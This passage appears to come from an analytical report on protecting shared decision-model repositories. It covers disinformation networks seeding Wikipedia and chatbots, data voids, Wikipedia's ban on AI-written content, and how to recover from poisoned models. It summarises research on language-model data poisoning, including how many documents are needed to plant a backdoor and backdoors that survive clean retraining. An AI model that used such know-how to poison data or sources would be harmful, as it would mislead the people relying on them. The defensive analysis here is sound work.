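An attacker can also corrupt the sources that a project's editors consult, without editing the project itself. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to an analysis by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). Nearly half were on Russian Wikipedia, and 133 were on the English edition. The count doesn't show who added the links or how many supported false claims.

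Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network affects chatbots. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that report for withholding some of its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Its own test, in April 2025, repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in reply to a narrow question that reputable outlets had not covered. It therefore blames "data voids", subjects with only bad sources available.

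A later study, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, tested only such subjects. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all answers. The two studies are compatible, since both found the problem where reliable coverage was missing. They differ mainly on how far hostile states create those gaps.

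Blocking the bad sites may not be enough. In a trial with Claude, excluding 191 sites kept them almost entirely out of the search results, but the number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly changed. The trial had only 34 matched pairs of answers, too few to detect a small effect.

The material may also enter the models' training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, compared with 37 a year earlier. It is less clear whether models absorb these pages, because developers filter the archive before training. The large open model that DFRLab tested was too old to have been trained on most Pravda pages. It completed an article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but no articles from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages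 in the archive.

Other operators are planning something closer to a false repository. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a Moscow agency's leaked plans to influence search engines and chatbots through a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites. The leaked files don't show whether the plans worked.

Data voids are normal in a repository of decision models. Most small rivers have one published flood model or none, so an attacker's model can be the only one an agent finds, without having to outrank a good one. Maintainers could label a model as the only one for its river, and ask a second modeller to build another when a decision is coming up.

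### Machine-written edits

AI has made plausible text easy to produce, but checking it still takes time. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that a measurable and growing share of the text in new Wikipedia articles is AI-generated. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned using language models to write or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the explanation that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports of problems involving these models.

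The earlier guideline only forbade generating new articles from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that under the new one, editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. An existing rule also lets administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that bogus content is a problem unless editors can delete it as quickly as others generate it.

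Enforcing the ban is difficult. *WETBench* (2025) found that machine-written text for specific editing tasks resembles human writing more closely than whole generated articles do. Under Wikipedia's policy, style alone is not enough evidence to punish anyone, and editors should consider whether the text meets the site's standards and look at the contributor's recent edits (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A repository should probably ask for evidence that a reviewer can check, rather than ask who or what wrote a model, since AI systems write good models too. Reviewing a model can still take much more work than producing one. If an agent can produce a plausible flood model every minute and a reviewer needs two hours to trace its inputs, the reviewer would need 120 hours to check one hour of the agent's output. Limiting how many unreviewed models each contributor may have would help, as long as contributors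 can't open more accounts. AI reviewers could do some of the checking, though *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* cites evidence that language models apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy differently from its editors.

### Recovering from a bad model

Suppose someone lowers a regional rainfall estimate that 200 towns' flood models import, and a reviewer notices a month later. The operators should act in this order:

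1. **Freeze.** They stop agents from loading the estimate and stop anyone from editing it. Mapbox locked its whole update process during its audit. A repository should freeze only the affected component and the models that depend on it, or an attacker could shut down the site with one false alarm.
2. **Find the last good version.** If they have a test that reveals the error, they can try the version halfway through the history and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough for 1,000 versions, provided that the error stayed in place once it appeared. They should then reapply any honest changes made since, and check everything else that the same contributor submitted.
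3. **Trace dependants.** Parent entries in the provenance records lead to the 200 flood models and anything built on those. Copies without such entries need a search for models that contain the same numbers.
4. **Notify.** The operators tell users which versions are wrong, since when, and in which direction.
5. **Recompute.** They rerun the dependent models with the corrected estimate. Each town then compares the old and new results with its own flip point, because the repository doesn't know local costs.
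6. **Review past decisions.** At the rate in the exposure estimate, a month of corruption means 600 wrong decisions among 60,000 queries. The users should start with those they can still change, such as a contract that nobody has signed.

Notification about retracted papers can fall short because RetractionBot puts its warning in an article's list of references, where many readers never look, and a person still has to correct the text. An AI agent is easier to reach because the repository can make its software reject the withdrawn version of a model until the user chooses a replacement.

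A repository also can't warn people who used a corrupted model if it keeps no record of them. But if it logs every query, anyone with access to the log could see what each town is considering, and the landowner would want that information. A reasonable compromise is to let users leave an address for warnings without recording their queries.

### Removing poison from a learned model

Operators can repair a readable model by changing the false 1% back to 2%, but a learned model usually has no such line to change, because later training builds on whatever the false record did. In the one-weight river model, after a false record lowered w by 0.1, 100 honest records brought it back to about 19.96. Adding back the 0.1 would then give about 20.06, an error in the other direction.

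If the operators have a copy of the weights from before the poisoning, they can restore it and train again from there. If the poison was in the original data, they have to retrain from scratch. DFRLab says a full retrain is the only fix once harmful content is in a model's weights.

That claim may be too strong for some kinds of poison. In the language-model experiments described earlier, further training on clean data weakened some poison but left one backdoor working. A repository should therefore use such training to limit the damage while it prepares a replacement.

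Retraining also depends on finding the poisoned data, though perhaps not all of it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, so finding 150 out of 250 would have been enough. That threshold may not hold elsewhere.

Splitting the data in advance reduces the retraining needed to remove false records. With the 51 voting models described earlier, the operators can retrain only the one trained on a false record, which takes about 2% of the computation needed to retrain them all. But if 250 false records were scattered at random, nearly every model would need retraining. If the operators have instead assigned all of each contributor's records to a single model, they can remove a dishonest contributor's records by retraining just that model. Anything others have built from the poisoned weights also needs replacing.

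### Can users of the Gaia Network simply roll back?

The designers of the Gaia Network argue that bad models only add noise, and that users can always return to an earlier state and recompute. Reverting works well when the model is readable, the history is complete and nobody has acted on the error. If the landowner's 1% gets into the hydrologist's model and a reviewer spots it before the council votes, the operators restore the 2% and the agent recalculates, which delays the town by an afternoon. OpenStreetMap's volunteers repaired their map just as easily.

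Averaging does not remove a manipulator's bias, however, because the false estimates all err in the same direction. Suppose 25 honest models estimate a 10% chance of a flood, each with a typical random error of 4 percentage points. Averaging reduces the typical error to 4 / √25 = 0.8 points. If five of the 25 instead belong to an attacker who reports zero, the average falls by 2 points to 8%, the probability at which the $4 million barrier only breaks even. Adding honest models dilutes this bias, unless the attacker adds false ones at the same rate.

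The designers also expect constant feedback from the real world to expose bad models. For rare floods, this feedback is very slow. If the true yearly chance of a flood is 2% and a false model gives 1%, most years pass without a flood under either figure, and it would take on average nearly 600 years of records from one river to favour the true figure by ten to one. Two hundred independent rivers whose models made the same error would provide that much evidence in about three years. The argument is therefore much stronger for a shared component that many places test at once than for one town's model.

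Undoing a Bayesian update is harder in a network than for a single agent. The earlier agent put the odds of an unsound dyke at 1 to 4 and received a forged report worth a factor of six. Suppose a neighbouring agent read the same report and passed on its revised belief, which the first agent counted as separate evidence. The first agent has now counted the forgery twice, which raises its odds to 36 to 4, a probability of 90%. When it learns of the forgery, it divides by six once and arrives at 60% instead of the original 20%. To get back to 20%, it needs a record of every route by which the report reached it.

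The comparison with an immune system has some support. The Wikidata program needed millions of past edits to learn to recognize vandalism, so old attacks help to catch new ones of the same kind. But English Wikipedia's experience with AI-generated text is evidence against the stronger claim that the network becomes more robust with every bad model. Its editors had to restrict what people could submit because they could not handle the volume.

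Gaia would let rival models coexist, so no administrator could impose one version on everybody. This would probably have helped dissenting editors on Croatian Wikipedia, but it might not have helped readers. They could already understand the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, yet the Croatian edition stayed captured for about ten years. Gaia's users could compare how well the models predict, a check that readers of history articles don't have. For rare floods, though, this comparison may not distinguish a good model from a bad one in time.

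A rollback also can't undo what people did, or failed to do, in the meantime. An agent that believed a forged report of a sound dyke may have cancelled the inspection that would have found the crack, and restoring the old odds doesn't mean the dyke gets inspected. If the council rejects the wall because of the false 1% and the river floods the following spring, the town will have to pay for the damage even if the repository has since corrected the estimate.
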